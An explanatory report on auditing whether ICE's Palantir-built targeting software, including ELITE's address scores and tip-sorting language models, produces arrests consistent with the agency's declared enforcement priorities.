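# Auditing whether AI-assisted enforcement targeting matches an agency's stated priorities

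## What it means to check enforcement targeting against a stated priority

Law enforcement agencies seldom have the staff to pursue everyone they lawfully could, so they say whom they will go after first. Auditing their targeting means comparing these stated priorities with the people they arrest and working out what caused any difference. Some agencies now use targeting platforms, which combine records about people and help officers decide whom to look for and where. Sellers often describe parts of these platforms as artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the argument in 2025 and 2026 over whether arrests match priorities has centered on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

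### ICE and the arrests it makes

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security and enforces immigration law inside the country, while Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department, works at or near the border. ICE's arrest branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, finds, arrests, detains and deports people through 25 field offices. It also runs three support centers that, according to ICE's *Enforcement and Removal Operations* page, use analytical tools to generate leads. A lead is a named person, usually with a likely address, whom officers might arrest. A second ICE branch, Homeland Security Investigations, investigates crimes such as drug smuggling.

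In fiscal year 2024, ICE reported 113,431 administrative arrests by the first branch and 32,608 criminal arrests by the second. *ICE Shatters Arrest and Deportation Records* (Smith, 2026), an article on a conservative website, put ICE's arrests for fiscal 2026 at over 491,000. Even at that pace, the agency has to choose whom to pursue. ICE says it prioritizes because limited resources keep it from acting on everyone it could deport, according to *Immigration Enforcement*, Gambler's report for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

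An "administrative" arrest is a civil one. A neutral judge or magistrate issues the warrant for a criminal arrest, but an ICE supervisor can issue the warrant for a civil immigration arrest, on probable cause that the person is removable (legally deportable). The person need not have committed a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Arrests in the Interior of the United States* (2025), some courts have ruled that officers violated the Constitution when they forced their way into a home with only an ICE warrant. Officers may also arrest someone without a warrant if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get one.

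Under ICE guidance in the *Excerpt from DOJ Guidance Memorandum* (2026), officers should have warrants for all their targets before a targeted operation begins. An auditor could therefore check the warrant dates, since a warrant dated after the officers set out suggests that the person was not one of their original targets.

Before 2025, most ICE arrests were custodial arrests, in which ICE takes custody of someone already in jail or prison. In the usual process described in the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE Arrests and Deportations from the U.S. Interior*, local police arrest a person and check their fingerprints against national databases. ICE receives possible matches and decides whether to ask the jail to hold the person. ICE's *Enforcement and Removal Presentation* calls this "significantly more efficient" than looking for people at large.

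A street arrest, which ICE calls an "at-large" arrest, is any ICE arrest that isn't custodial. Despite the name, the category includes arrests in homes, in immigration courts and at check-in appointments at ICE's own offices. There were 33,243 street arrests in fiscal 2024, 29% of the branch's total. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) found that custodial arrests roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and January 2026, while street arrests grew elevenfold.

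Custodial and street arrests give an auditor different information about targeting. In a custodial arrest, local police have already picked the person and ICE decides only whether to take them, though Blair and Hausman note that under President Biden, ICE often declined people who fell outside its priorities. In a street arrest, ICE chooses the person itself, so its software can have more influence on who is arrested.

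Collateral arrests are arrests of people whom officers came across while looking for someone else or searching an area. The term describes how ICE found the person, not where. Fortune (2025) followed ICE officers in Maryland on a day in January 2025 when they arrested 13 people across the state, nine of them targets and four collateral. One of the four had a conviction for aggravated theft. Whether an arrest was collateral or planned therefore doesn't determine whether it fits the agency's priorities.

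ICE's released data began to label arrests "targeted" or "collateral" only in 2026. *ICE labeled 1,300 arrests during Operation Metro Surge as 'collateral'* (Chen, 2026) reports that about 35% of 3,785 arrests during a surge of federal agents into Minnesota were labeled collateral, compared with 19% in the three months before. The labels are questionable, though. Agents in Minneapolis chased a Venezuelan man by car because they had mistaken him for someone else, yet the record matching his arrest is labeled "targeted". ICE did not give Chen a definition of "collateral", and it disputes the accuracy of the whole dataset.

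### From the priority to the arrest record

Between an agency's announcement and a row in its database lie several steps, and different people control them.

1. The declared priority is what the agency says, publicly or in policy, about whom it will pursue first. The ICE official whom Fortune interviewed in Maryland named threats to public safety and national security. Later in 2025 the slogan was "worst of the worst".
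2. A written rule turns the priority into instructions, for example a memo that lists which convictions count.
3. The operating metric is the quantity that staff, contractors or software are in practice rewarded for raising. In August 2026, according to CBS News' *ICE arrested a record number of people without criminal records* (2026), the White House was pushing ICE to reach 2,000 arrests a day.
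4. The software output is the list, map or score that reaches officers.
5. The officer's choice covers which leads to follow up and whom else to arrest on the way.
6. The recorded arrest is what someone then types into the database. Kocher, in *A First Look at the Latest ICE Arrest Data*, lists fields for the date, the method of arrest, the person's criminality and the citizenship country, among others.

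A hypothetical case shows how far arrests can drift from a stated priority even when nobody disobeys an order. Suppose a field office could lawfully arrest 1,000 people in its area, of whom 50 have a conviction for violence. Headquarters announces that violent offenders come first. But the memo that follows uses the term "criminal aliens", defined as anyone with a conviction or a pending charge. That definition covers 300 people, many of whom did nothing worse than drive without a license. Headquarters also wants 20 arrests a week, and it counts every arrest equally, whether it took ten minutes or four days.

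So the office sets its software to rank the 300 by how likely each person is to be at a known address. This puts people with a lease and a steady job above people who keep moving, and only four of the first 40 have a violent conviction. Officers arrest 12 of those 40, including one with a violent conviction. They also arrest eight other people they happen to meet, none with any record, which brings the total to 20. The arrest form defaults to "targeted", and three of the eight go into the database that way.

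One in 20 of the people the office arrested had a conviction for violence, the same share as among the 1,000 people it could have arrested (the candidate pool). Random selection from the pool would, on average, have done as well. The office can still truthfully report that it hit its number and that 60% of those it arrested were criminal aliens.

Someone who saw only the database could not tell whether the memo, the weekly number, the sort order or the officers had caused this, so each step needs its own evidence. The same figures could come from an office that spent most of the week looking for the 50 and failed to find them.

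The pressure to meet a weekly number has some real basis. A woman interviewed by the Times of San Diego said that targeted arrests take investigation, and that such a slow method "just would not yield the kind of numbers" ICE had orders to produce. This is one person's account of a motive, and testing it would require contracts, orders and testimony.

### Lawful, accurate, or in line with the priority

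People may object that an arrest was illegal, that officers got the wrong person, or that the agency had promised to pursue somebody else first. A priority audit addresses the third objection. The other two get more attention, partly because a single case can prove them.

Courts decide whether targeting is lawful. In September 2026, for example, Latino residents of Maryland filed a proposed class action over warrantless arrests. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues guidance on arrest warrants and warrantless arrests*, they claim that ICE makes such arrests without judging whether the particular person is likely to escape, and that unattainable arrest targets drive the practice. A win would establish that ICE broke the law, but not what share of the people arrested belonged to a priority group. The law is also a poor guide to the priority because, as the Congressional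 Research Service points out, priorities change with each administration's aims, while the statutes behind ICE's arrests have stayed largely the same.

Accuracy concerns whether the person is who the officers think they are, and whether the facts on file are true. The clearest failures are arrests of U.S. citizens, whom ICE cannot deport. *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents* is a catalog ProPublica compiled because the government does not track how often this happens.

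An arrest can be lawful, accurate or consistent with the stated priority without being the other two. Officers who break into a convicted murderer's home with only an ICE warrant may have followed the priority and violated the Constitution. Officers who arrest a cook with an expired visa and a clean record, on a valid warrant and under the right name, have acted lawfully and accurately. Whether they followed the priority depends on whom else they could have looked for that morning, so judging it requires looking at many arrests and having some idea of the candidate pool.

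ICE has an answer to critics who cite the cook's case. The official in Maryland said that public safety cases remained the top priority but that "nobody has a free pass anymore". On that view, a priority sets the order in which ICE handles cases but exempts no one, so a low-priority arrest doesn't contradict the stated priority. Blair and Hausman interpret the arrest data differently, and write that the administration decided to stop prioritizing by factors such as criminal convictions. Both sides can agree on the arrest counts but disagree about what ICE promised.

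### Who does the checking, and what they can see

Journalists, researchers, litigants and legislators are outsiders because none of them has a legal right to inspect ICE's databases directly. They work with what the agency publishes, what a judge orders it to release and what somebody leaks.

Journalists can get documents that the agency did not mean to publish. CBS News' *Less than 14% of those arrested by ICE in Trump's 1st year* (2026), for example, draws on unpublished department statistics. Asking directly is less effective. When reporters for The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* asked about ImmigrationOS, a platform Palantir is building for ICE, neither ICE nor Palantir would disclose how many people the platform tracks, which agencies' data it uses or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity.

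Researchers depend heavily on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if refused. Blair and Hausman's Deportation Data Project got its data through such a suit. The data has one row per arrest, without names, and runs up to March 10, 2026. It contains errors, and Kocher complains that ICE hands over bad data even under a federal judge's order, with the worst errors in the deportation records.

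A lawsuit over an arrest policy can force an agency to disclose documents it would not otherwise release. CBS News learned from a memo disclosed in federal court that ICE had widened the grounds for arresting people without a warrant.

Even legislators have limited access to the data. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, told CNN (2026) that "we don't have access to the data". Members can ask the department's inspector general to investigate, who may decline or delay. In April 2026, 36 members requested a review of ICE's public system for locating detainees. The August 31 reply did not promise an investigation, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a second request in November.

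The inspector general at Homeland Security, Joseph Cuffari, has a statutory right to all the department's records, with two narrow exceptions, but the department has resisted. Cuffari reported in a letter to Congress, later released by the Democratic senator Peters (2026), that ICE had revoked his office's access to its Enforcement Integrated Database on November 19, 2025, after about ten years. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations* (2026), the department's general counsel wanted more justification for such requests and warned that complaining to Congress would be in "bad faith". In the month Cuffari wrote, the public could download ICE's arrest records from the Deportation Data Project.

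The office still produces findings that no outsider could. *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes one such report, from August 2026, about millions spent on inadequate tools while ICE's investigators shifted from drug cases to immigration. But none of the eight reviews of immigration enforcement that the office announced in February 2026 was about whether arrests follow the declared priorities.

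GAO works for Congress, not the department. It can evaluate a program on its own initiative, and must do so when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. If an agency withholds a record, GAO can request it in writing, and the agency has 20 days to answer. After that, under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, GAO can report the refusal to Congress or go to court. This access matters because public figures can be incomplete. *Immigration Enforcement* (2024), the report by Gambler cited earlier, shows that ICE's public figures leave out tens of thousands of people it detained, so an outsider relying on them would undercount detentions.

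### What "AI" covers

Sellers and officials use "AI" for several kinds of software that fail in different ways. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can pull an address or a date out of a scanned police report. It may misread the page, which an auditor can catch by comparing its answer with the original. A scoring model estimates a number from past data, such as how likely a person is to live at a certain address. An auditor has to test how often its estimates are right and whether they measure anything the agency said it cared about. Many products sold as AI also contain ordinary database rules, such as "show everyone in this county with a final deportation order". These rules involve no learning, and anyone who can get the text of one can check it by reading it. AI-assisted targeting means any process in which language models or scoring models help decide whose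 name reaches an officer, usually alongside many plain rules. An auditor has to separate these parts in ImmigrationOS and ELITE, ICE's tool for finding leads, before anyone can say which part led to a person's selection.

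## How ICE's software turns records into people to arrest

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), an app built by the US data-analytics company Palantir, shows ICE officers possible deportation targets on a map, with a likely address for each. The app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, according to five ICE officials cited in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

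Before a person appears on the map, the software has to collect records, work out which ones belong to the same person, find an address and estimate whether it is current. Officers then filter the results, pick people and pass the names to a team. ICE could apply its declared priority or depart from it at any of these steps.

### ICM, ImmigrationOS and ELITE

*All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, an American Civil Liberties Union overview (Feng and Stanley, 2026), reports that Palantir has run Investigative Case Management (ICM) for ICE since 2014. Investigators use ICM to build and track cases, and can search connected databases for a person's relatives, employer, phone records, immigration history and addresses. It holds records on US citizens as well as immigrants. Its main users were criminal investigators at Homeland Security Investigations, not the officers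 who carry out deportations.

That changed in early 2025. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* reproduces an internal Palantir page about a three-week project to build a prototype for immigration officers. The prototype was meant to show officers the location and criminal history of people with a final order of removal, and to "increase focus on the most serious criminals". ICE then expanded the ICM contract to cover targeting, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and deportation logistics.

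ImmigrationOS, which ICE announced in April 2025 as an addition to ICM, has the same three functions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists violent criminals, gang members and visa overstays among the people the software should help ICE find. By the time ICE described the product, the priority group had already grown beyond the prototype's, which was people with final orders, starting with the worst criminals. Someone who overstays a visa may have neither a final order nor a criminal record.

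It is less clear where ELITE fits. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes it as the layer officers see, with ICM and ImmigrationOS combining the records underneath. In this account, ELITE also appears to draw on the Data Analysis System, an ICE database for locating deportable people. Palantir (2026), in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls ELITE part of a pilot project. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, concluded in September 2026 that the public record doesn't settle the contractual relationship. A records request for ImmigrationOS logs might therefore not cover ELITE's.

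Sources also disagree about when ELITE started. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) public inventory of AI uses, lists June 7, 2025 as its operational date. AFSC (2026), a factsheet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker campaign group, dates Palantir's design work to that September. Loftus writes that it appeared on officers' phones during the Minneapolis surge the following winter. These could be the dates of first use, a contract change and a wider rollout. To compare arrests before and after ELITE, an auditor would need to know when each field office got it.

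### From a record to a scored address

ELITE uses records from ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database, which covers arrests, detentions and deportations. A user guide described in 404 Media's *'ELITE'* also lists data from the Department of Health and Human Services, from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for immigration benefits, and from "CLEAR", which is probably a commercial people-search product from Thomson Reuters. According to EFF, the health department's data includes records from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

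The choice of sources affects who is easy to find. Criminal records can show whether someone belongs to a priority group, while benefits and commercial records mostly show where someone lives. Adding address data therefore helps officers most in finding people who aren't hiding.

The software then has to join the records that belong to one person. Officers can search ELITE by name, date of birth or Alien Number, the unique number the government assigns to an immigrant. Joining records correctly lets ICE apply its priority, because officers can see a conviction from one database next to an address from another. But if two men share a name and a birthday, and the software gives one man's robbery conviction to the other, the wrong man will look like a priority case and the robber won't. An auditor could check a random sample of joined records against fingerprints, and would also need to look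 for records that should have been joined but weren't.

The federal government normally explains a system's data sources and safeguards in a privacy assessment. According to Loftus, the law requires one for ELITE, but the department never published it.

At the next step, language models extract addresses from warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions). According to the DHS inventory, these are commercial models not trained on ICE's data, and officers review the results. A model could still pick up a former address, or a relative's address on the same page. Checking a few hundred extracted addresses against the original documents would show how often this happens.

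This step could help ICE follow its priority, because the models extract addresses from criminal records and so add addresses only for people with a criminal history. However, they extract an address from a ten-year-old shoplifting record the same way they do from a murder warrant.

ELITE then gives each address a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two examples in the guide have scores of 98.95 and 77.25. According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is, neither of which relates to what the person did. For example, sorting by score would put a woman who overstayed a visa, and whose address record is a month old and scores 97, ahead of a man with a manslaughter conviction whose address record is two years old and scores 62.

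The score can support the priority. If officers first narrow the list to people with convictions for violence and then sort by score, they will reach violent offenders sooner than without it. But if they sort the whole list by score, they will first reach whoever is easiest to find.

### Filters, dossiers and the map

404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* published a version of the guide in January 2026. The main screen for finding people is the "Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab", a map of potential targets. Officers can filter the map by headings including "Bios & IDs", "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality". They can select people one at a time, or draw a shape on the map and see everyone inside it. The guide also describes a heat map.

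Selecting someone opens a dossier with the person's name, photo, date of birth, Alien Number and full address, along with the source of the address and its score. Officers can look up as many as 50 people at once and export lists of targets. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out.

The criminality filter is the most direct way to apply a priority such as "violent offenders first". How well it works depends on how broad its categories are and whether officers use it. An auditor would need the full list of options and a log of which ones officers switched on for each search.

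The order of the steps matters too. An officer can filter for violent convictions across a whole city and then look at where those people live. Or the officer can draw a shape around an apartment complex, see 60 people, and plan a morning operation there, even if only two of them have a violent conviction. Palantir says ELITE is for finding the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final orders or serious charges, and not for finding places where many deportable people live. But an ICE officer has testified to using it to look for denser areas. Search logs could show how often officers choose the people first and how often they choose the area first.

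Headquarters can also set a priority directly in the software. The guide describes a filter for "Special Operations", which are groups of people ICE's leaders have picked out in advance. Officers learn when to use it from their leaders or their leaders' announcements. A group of people with murder convictions would match the declared priority better than any group a field office could put together, but a group chosen by nationality might not match it at all.

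For special operations, EFF quotes an instruction to disable filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". If one of those filters limits the map to people with serious convictions, the map no longer reflects that priority once the filter is off. An auditor would therefore want the filter settings, the criteria for each special operation, and the names on its list.

After choosing people, officers decide which leads to pursue and share them across offices. The guide reminds officers to confirm that each person is removable before acting. A person can be removable whether they have a long criminal record or none.

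Arrests can also depart from the agency's priorities once a team reaches a target's home. Matthew Elliston, an assistant director at ICE, spoke about the technology at a trade show in Phoenix in 2026. Harici's *Palantir systems give ICE agents access to 20 million-person target list*, a summary of 404 Media's interviews with four attendees, reports Elliston as saying that the system can direct officers to a person's home and that they can then check for other targets nearby. Those targets might be lower priorities, but arresting them takes little extra time because the team is already there.

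Elliston also said that officers had 20 million potential targets on their iPhones. At the rate of roughly 491,000 arrests reported for fiscal 2026, ICE would arrest about one in 40 of them in a year. With a list that long, the filters and sort order largely determine who gets arrested.

Elliston also said that Palantir's technology had raised ICE's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to just under 80%. Better addresses could explain this, but so could a switch to easier targets. Suppose officers find 90% of targets with settled lives and 20% of those who move around a lot, with or without the software. Raising the share of settled people among the targets from 10% to 85% would then raise the overall success rate from 27% to 79.5%. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need the success rate for each kind of target before and after ICE began using the technology.

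Elliston also said that work that once took hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. ICE could use the time saved to find violent offenders who move often, or to visit more people who are easy to find.

### Testing the address score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often its prediction is true. If a score of 90 means a 90% chance that the person lives at the address, then about 90 out of 100 addresses with that score should be right. The number will vary by chance, typically by about 3 (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1). About 97% of the time, it should fall between 84 and 96. If only 70 addresses were correct, the score would be far too high.

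Officers' visits don't directly measure whether an address score is accurate, because people may be out. Suppose officers visit 100 addresses scored 90. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 90 of those addresses are correct. If people are home for 70% of visits to correct addresses, officers should find 63 people (90 × 0.7). An auditor who expected 90 would wrongly conclude that the score was inflated. A test of the score has to distinguish wrong addresses from correct ones where the person was out.

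ICE may also never have meant the score as a percentage, although the officer who testified called it "a probability". A formula based on the source and age of an address could produce a 90 without anyone having checked that such addresses are right 90% of the time. If the score is only a ranking, the fair test is whether addresses scored 95 are right more often than addresses scored 75.

For either test, an auditor would need:

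- every visit, including those that ended without an arrest. ICE's released arrest data leaves out the failures, so it can't be used to work out a success rate;
- the score that officers saw on the day, since newer records may have changed it;
- the time of the visit and what officers learned, such as whether the person was there, was out, or had moved away;
- the address itself, because ten visits to one apartment building tell an auditor less than ten visits to different places;
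- the addresses that officers saw and decided not to visit. If they skip the ones that look wrong, the score will seem better than it is.

Some of this information should exist, because Palantir says that its platforms log every interaction in a record that nobody can erase, starting when data enters the system. The log should help reconstruct searches and the scores shown on screen, but it would contain the result of a visit only if somebody entered it. EFF objects that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and then changes something.

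Even a perfectly calibrated score can give an office a reason to neglect its priority. Suppose a team has time for 20 visits a week, and the violent offenders in its area have addresses that score 60, while everyone else's score 90. If everybody is at home, visiting 20 violent offenders leads to 12 arrests, and visiting 20 other people leads to 18. Following the priority means six fewer arrests a week, which matters to a manager whom headquarters judges by the number of arrests.

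### Sorting tips from the public

ICE also uses language models to process tips that people submit online, with the aim of getting to urgent ones sooner. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, another entry in the department's inventory, dates this system to May 2025 and names Palantir as the vendor. For each tip, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list for Homeland Security Investigations. Analysts can also click a button to translate the description in a non-English tip.

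ICE could apply a priority here by choosing which categories count as urgent, but the model's summary of a tip could leave out the facts that make it a priority. For example, a tip in Spanish might say that a man overstayed his visa and threatened a neighbor with a gun. If the summary mentions only the visa, a busy analyst may never open the original. To test for this, an auditor could ask analysts to sort a random sample of tips without seeing the model's work, and then compare the results. The sample should include plenty of tips that the model placed in less urgent categories, where mistakes are least likely to be noticed, and the auditor should count errors separately for each language.

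Sorting tips accurately wouldn't make them a good guide to who is dangerous, because people report those they know about, and sometimes those they dislike.

It isn't clear whether a tip can put someone on ELITE's map. The inventory lists the tip tool under a system called "Case Management & Analytics" and ELITE under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service", and neither entry mentions the other. The categories also come from the branch that investigates crimes, so many tips may never reach deportation officers.

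### Changes in autumn 2026

ICE is moving more of its records onto Palantir's software. The Visa Security Program Tracking System holds the case records behind visa screening, and on October 7, ICE published its justification for moving it to Palantir's Foundry platform without competitive bidding. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that the document gives no schedule and that the current contractor will keep the old system running for up to two years.

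Nothing in Tang's account indicates that visa records will feed ELITE, though the move could make it easier to connect them. Palantir says it keeps each customer's system separate, but ICE would be the customer for both. If the two were connected, the quality of the visa records would affect targeting. In 2022 the department's inspector general found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files didn't contain enough support for the analysts' conclusions, and all three of the resulting recommendations were still open in October 2026. If such a conclusion became a filter in ELITE, someone could look like a security threat because of one analyst's poor notes.

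ICE is also shutting down RAVEn, an analytics platform that Homeland Security Investigations built for itself at a cost of more than $150 million. An inspector general's report in August found that agents in six of the eleven field offices it examined had largely stopped using it. Anyone who wants to compare targeting before and after the change should ask ICE early to preserve the old system's logs.

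Voter records may also be going into ELITE. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) describes internal ICE reports that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through a FOIA lawsuit. In a July report, ICE listed data on voters in six states as "pending Palantir entry into" ELITE, but this does not show whether the data was ever entered. State voter rolls contain very few noncitizens, so they would do little to help ICE decide whom it can deport. They could supply newer addresses for people already in the system, or they could add millions of citizens to the records that officers search. An auditor would need to find out which, because adding citizens would raise the risk of mistaken matches.

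## Turning a stated priority into something that can be tested

ELITE's criminality filter can put violent offenders first only if someone has defined who counts as one. An auditor needs the same definition to compare arrests with the priority, and also has to know what evidence places a person in the group and what the agency has promised to do about the group before it pursues anyone else.

The slogan "worst of the worst" doesn't define a priority precisely enough to test. According to Fortune (2025), Tricia McLaughlin of DHS said in July 2025 that Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, had ordered ICE to pursue the worst of the worst, "including gang members, murderers, and rapists". The word "including" leaves the list open. The same month, Noem gave reporters a different list: violent criminals, people with final removal orders, and "those that are breaking our laws". The last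 group could cover almost anyone ICE can deport.

DHS also applies the slogan broadly. Newsroom America's *ICE Arrests Sexual Predators and Violent Assailants in 'Worst of the Worst'* (2026), based on a DHS release from December 1, 2026, names five men. One was convicted of attempted sexual assault and attempted kidnapping, but another was convicted of drug possession, and a third of simple assault, resisting arrest, public drunkenness and harassment. Reason's *The Feds' 'Worst of the Worst' Database Is Stuffed With Nonviolent Offenders* (2025) found that the department's online "worst of the worst" database lists thousands of people for minor offenses. If a drug possession conviction is enough, hardly any arrest of a person with a criminal record could contradict the slogan.

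### The 2021 memo

The Biden administration put its priorities in writing. Mayorkas (2021), in *Guidelines for the Enforcement of Civil Immigration Law*, a memo he issued as Homeland Security secretary, named three groups:

- threats to national security, such as people suspected of terrorism or espionage;
- people who pose "a current threat to public safety", typically because of serious criminal conduct;
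- threats to border security, meaning people caught trying to enter unlawfully and people who had entered unlawfully after November 1, 2020.

An auditor could use an entry date to check whether someone belongs in the border group. Membership in the public safety group is much harder to check, because Mayorkas ruled out "bright lines or categories". Officers had to weigh factors such as the gravity of the offense and the use of a weapon against others such as old age, military service and long residence in the country. He told them not to rely on a conviction or a database search alone.

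Two people with the same robbery conviction could therefore get different treatment, and both decisions could follow the memo. Under this memo, a software filter for convictions could only have been a first step, and counting convictions wouldn't show whether officers complied. An auditor would have to read case files, check whether officers had obtained the full record, and see whether independent reviewers reached the same answer from the same file.

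Mayorkas also wrote that being removable should not alone be the basis for enforcement. The guidance "does not compel an action to be taken or not taken", so officers kept the final say, but he required a review of decisions in the first 90 days and detailed data on enforcement actions. *DHS Enforcement Prioritites*, a dataset in the federal data catalog, covers arrests and detainers (requests that a jail hold someone for ICE) under the priorities. A written rule gives officials something to record, even when it leaves a lot to judgment.

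Critics thought the memo committed ICE to far too much restraint. Arthur (2021), in *New Mayorkas Memo Further Guts Immigration Enforcement*, called it a "de facto amnesty" that would make it harder to get criminals off the street. Arthur, a former immigration judge, works at the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors stricter controls.

### The 2025 order

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14159, the White House's *Protecting the American People Against Invasion* (2025). He revoked President Biden's order on enforcement priorities and told agencies to withdraw guidance based on it. Three parts of the new order bear on whom ICE should pursue:

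- Section 2 makes it policy to enforce the law against "all inadmissible and removable aliens", and "particularly" those who threaten safety or security.
- Section 4 tells the Homeland Security secretary to enable the head of ICE to set priorities that protect public safety and national security, including by enforcing final orders of removal.
- Section 7 makes failure to register with the government, as the law requires of many noncitizens, a "civil and criminal enforcement priority".

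A man with a manslaughter conviction, a woman with a ten-year-old removal order and a cook who never registered all belong to groups that the order singles out. The order doesn't rank those groups, so officers can't tell from the text whom to visit first. The word "particularly" adds emphasis without specifying how much. Trump left the priorities to the agency, and an editor's note in H2O's *Executive Order 14159, Jan. 20, 2025 ("Protecting the American People Against Invasion")*, an online law casebook, records no public guidance comparable to the memo from his first term.

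The first-term guidance set priorities without exempting anyone. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE implements EO 13767 and 13768*, ICE's 2017 memo directed officers to act against all removable people they encountered and to prioritize those who had been convicted of a crime, faced charges or had committed an offense.

Trump's 2025 order removed the old ranking, but section 4 still calls for priorities that protect the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further than the text when it argues that the order told ICE to stop prioritizing people by the threat they pose to public safety. Blair and Hausman conclude that ICE no longer prioritizes by conviction, but they are describing its practice, not the order.

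The text an auditor uses can affect what the audit finds. East, Patler and Cox (2026), in *ICE Arrests across Trump's First and Second Terms*, found that the share of arrested people with convictions had fallen, and described "a substantial gap between political rhetoric and reality". The gap is between the arrests and the slogan, because the order sets no share or sequence that the arrests could fail to meet.

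Officials have continued to send both messages. *ICE Touts Record Arrest Numbers Days After Trump Called Policy ‘Too Tough’* (Rahman, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement in which Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, celebrated the highest arrest total in ICE's history and said that Trump had "unleashed" the agency on "illegal aliens" in general. Less than three weeks later, DHS was again announcing "worst of the worst" arrests.

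### A rule for Minnesota

ICE came closest to a testable rule in January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. *ICE officers in Minnesota directed not to interact with ‘agitators’* (Reuters, in Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes an internal email with new guidance from Marcos Charles, the head of ICE's arrest branch: "ALL TARGETS MUST HAVE A CRIMINAL NEXUS." According to the email, a criminal nexus included arrests as well as convictions.

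An auditor could test this rule because it specifies a place, a start date and a group, although it defines the group broadly enough to include someone whom police once arrested and never charged. The rule applies only to targets, so a collateral arrest of someone with no record wouldn't break it. The obvious test is to look for people with no criminal history among the Minnesota arrests made after the email went out and labeled "targeted", though those labels are unreliable.

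But the email may never have become policy. A White House spokesperson, quoted by Salon (2026), said that such guidance should count as policy only when "officially issued". An auditor would need the final instruction and the dates it applied before calling an arrest a breach.

### Four forms a priority can take

Even with an agreed definition of the group, "we prioritize violent offenders" could be any of four promises:

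1. **Exclusive:** officers pursue only violent offenders.
2. **Strict ranking:** officers pursue violent offenders first, and others only when they run out of violent offenders to look for.
3. **Weighted:** a violent offender counts for more than another person, but officers may also consider how hard each one is to find.
4. **Minimum effort:** the agency devotes at least a certain amount of work to violent offenders, and may do what it likes with the rest of its time.

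The hypothetical field office described earlier shows how much a test's result depends on the form of the stated priority. The office arrested 20 people, 12 from a list of 40 leads and eight whom officers encountered by chance. Only one of the 20 had a violent conviction, and that person was on the list.

If the priority was exclusive, 19 of the 20 arrests violated it. If it covered only planned targets, as the Minnesota rule did, 11 violated it. One clear case contradicts an exclusive rule, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the people ICE did not arrest.

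Under a strict ranking, the auditor needs to know about the leads that did not end in an arrest. Four of the 40 leads were people with violent convictions, and officers arrested one. Officers broke the ranking if they pursued anyone without such a conviction before trying the other three, but they may have kept to it if they tried all three first and found nobody home. To check, the auditor needs the list of usable leads on each day and the order in which officers pursued them.

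The agency also has to say what "run out" means. The Washington Examiner's *Seven in 10 ICE arrests under Trump have criminal histories* (2025) cites a count of 425,000 "criminal illegal immigrants" still at large. If ICE had to find all of them before pursuing anyone else, it did not follow the ranking. Cato similarly argues that ICE could send more agents after convicted people. A fairer test would leave out people ICE had no usable address for. It might also leave out most custodial arrests, since collecting someone from a jail takes little time away from the search for someone more dangerous.

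For a weighted priority, the natural first check is the selection ratio, a group's share of those arrested divided by its share of the candidate pool. In the hypothetical office, violent offenders made up 5% of both, so the ratio is 1 and there's no sign that they were given more weight. But this doesn't prove the office ignored the weight, because violent offenders may be harder to find.

Suppose headquarters decides that arresting one violent offender is worth five other arrests. Looking for a violent offender who frequently moves takes eight hours and succeeds 20% of the time, or 0.025 arrests an hour. Looking for someone with a settled life takes two hours and succeeds 90% of the time, or 0.45 arrests an hour. Multiplying the first figure by five raises it to only 0.125, so the office still does better by looking for the settled person. The weight would have to exceed 18 (0.45 ÷ 0.025)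 before the violent offender took priority.

An agency that never states how much extra weight it gives violent offenders can defend almost any pattern of arrests. The best evidence against it would come from leads that were equally easy to pursue. When only one of two such leads involves a violent offender, any weight above one puts that person first, so an office that regularly chose the other person wasn't applying such a weight.

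Whether an agency has kept a minimum-effort promise depends on the hours it spent on the priority, not on shares of arrests. An office that spent most of its week on failed searches for violent offenders could have kept this promise. Showing that it broke the promise would require evidence beyond arrest data, such as timesheets and records of failed visits.

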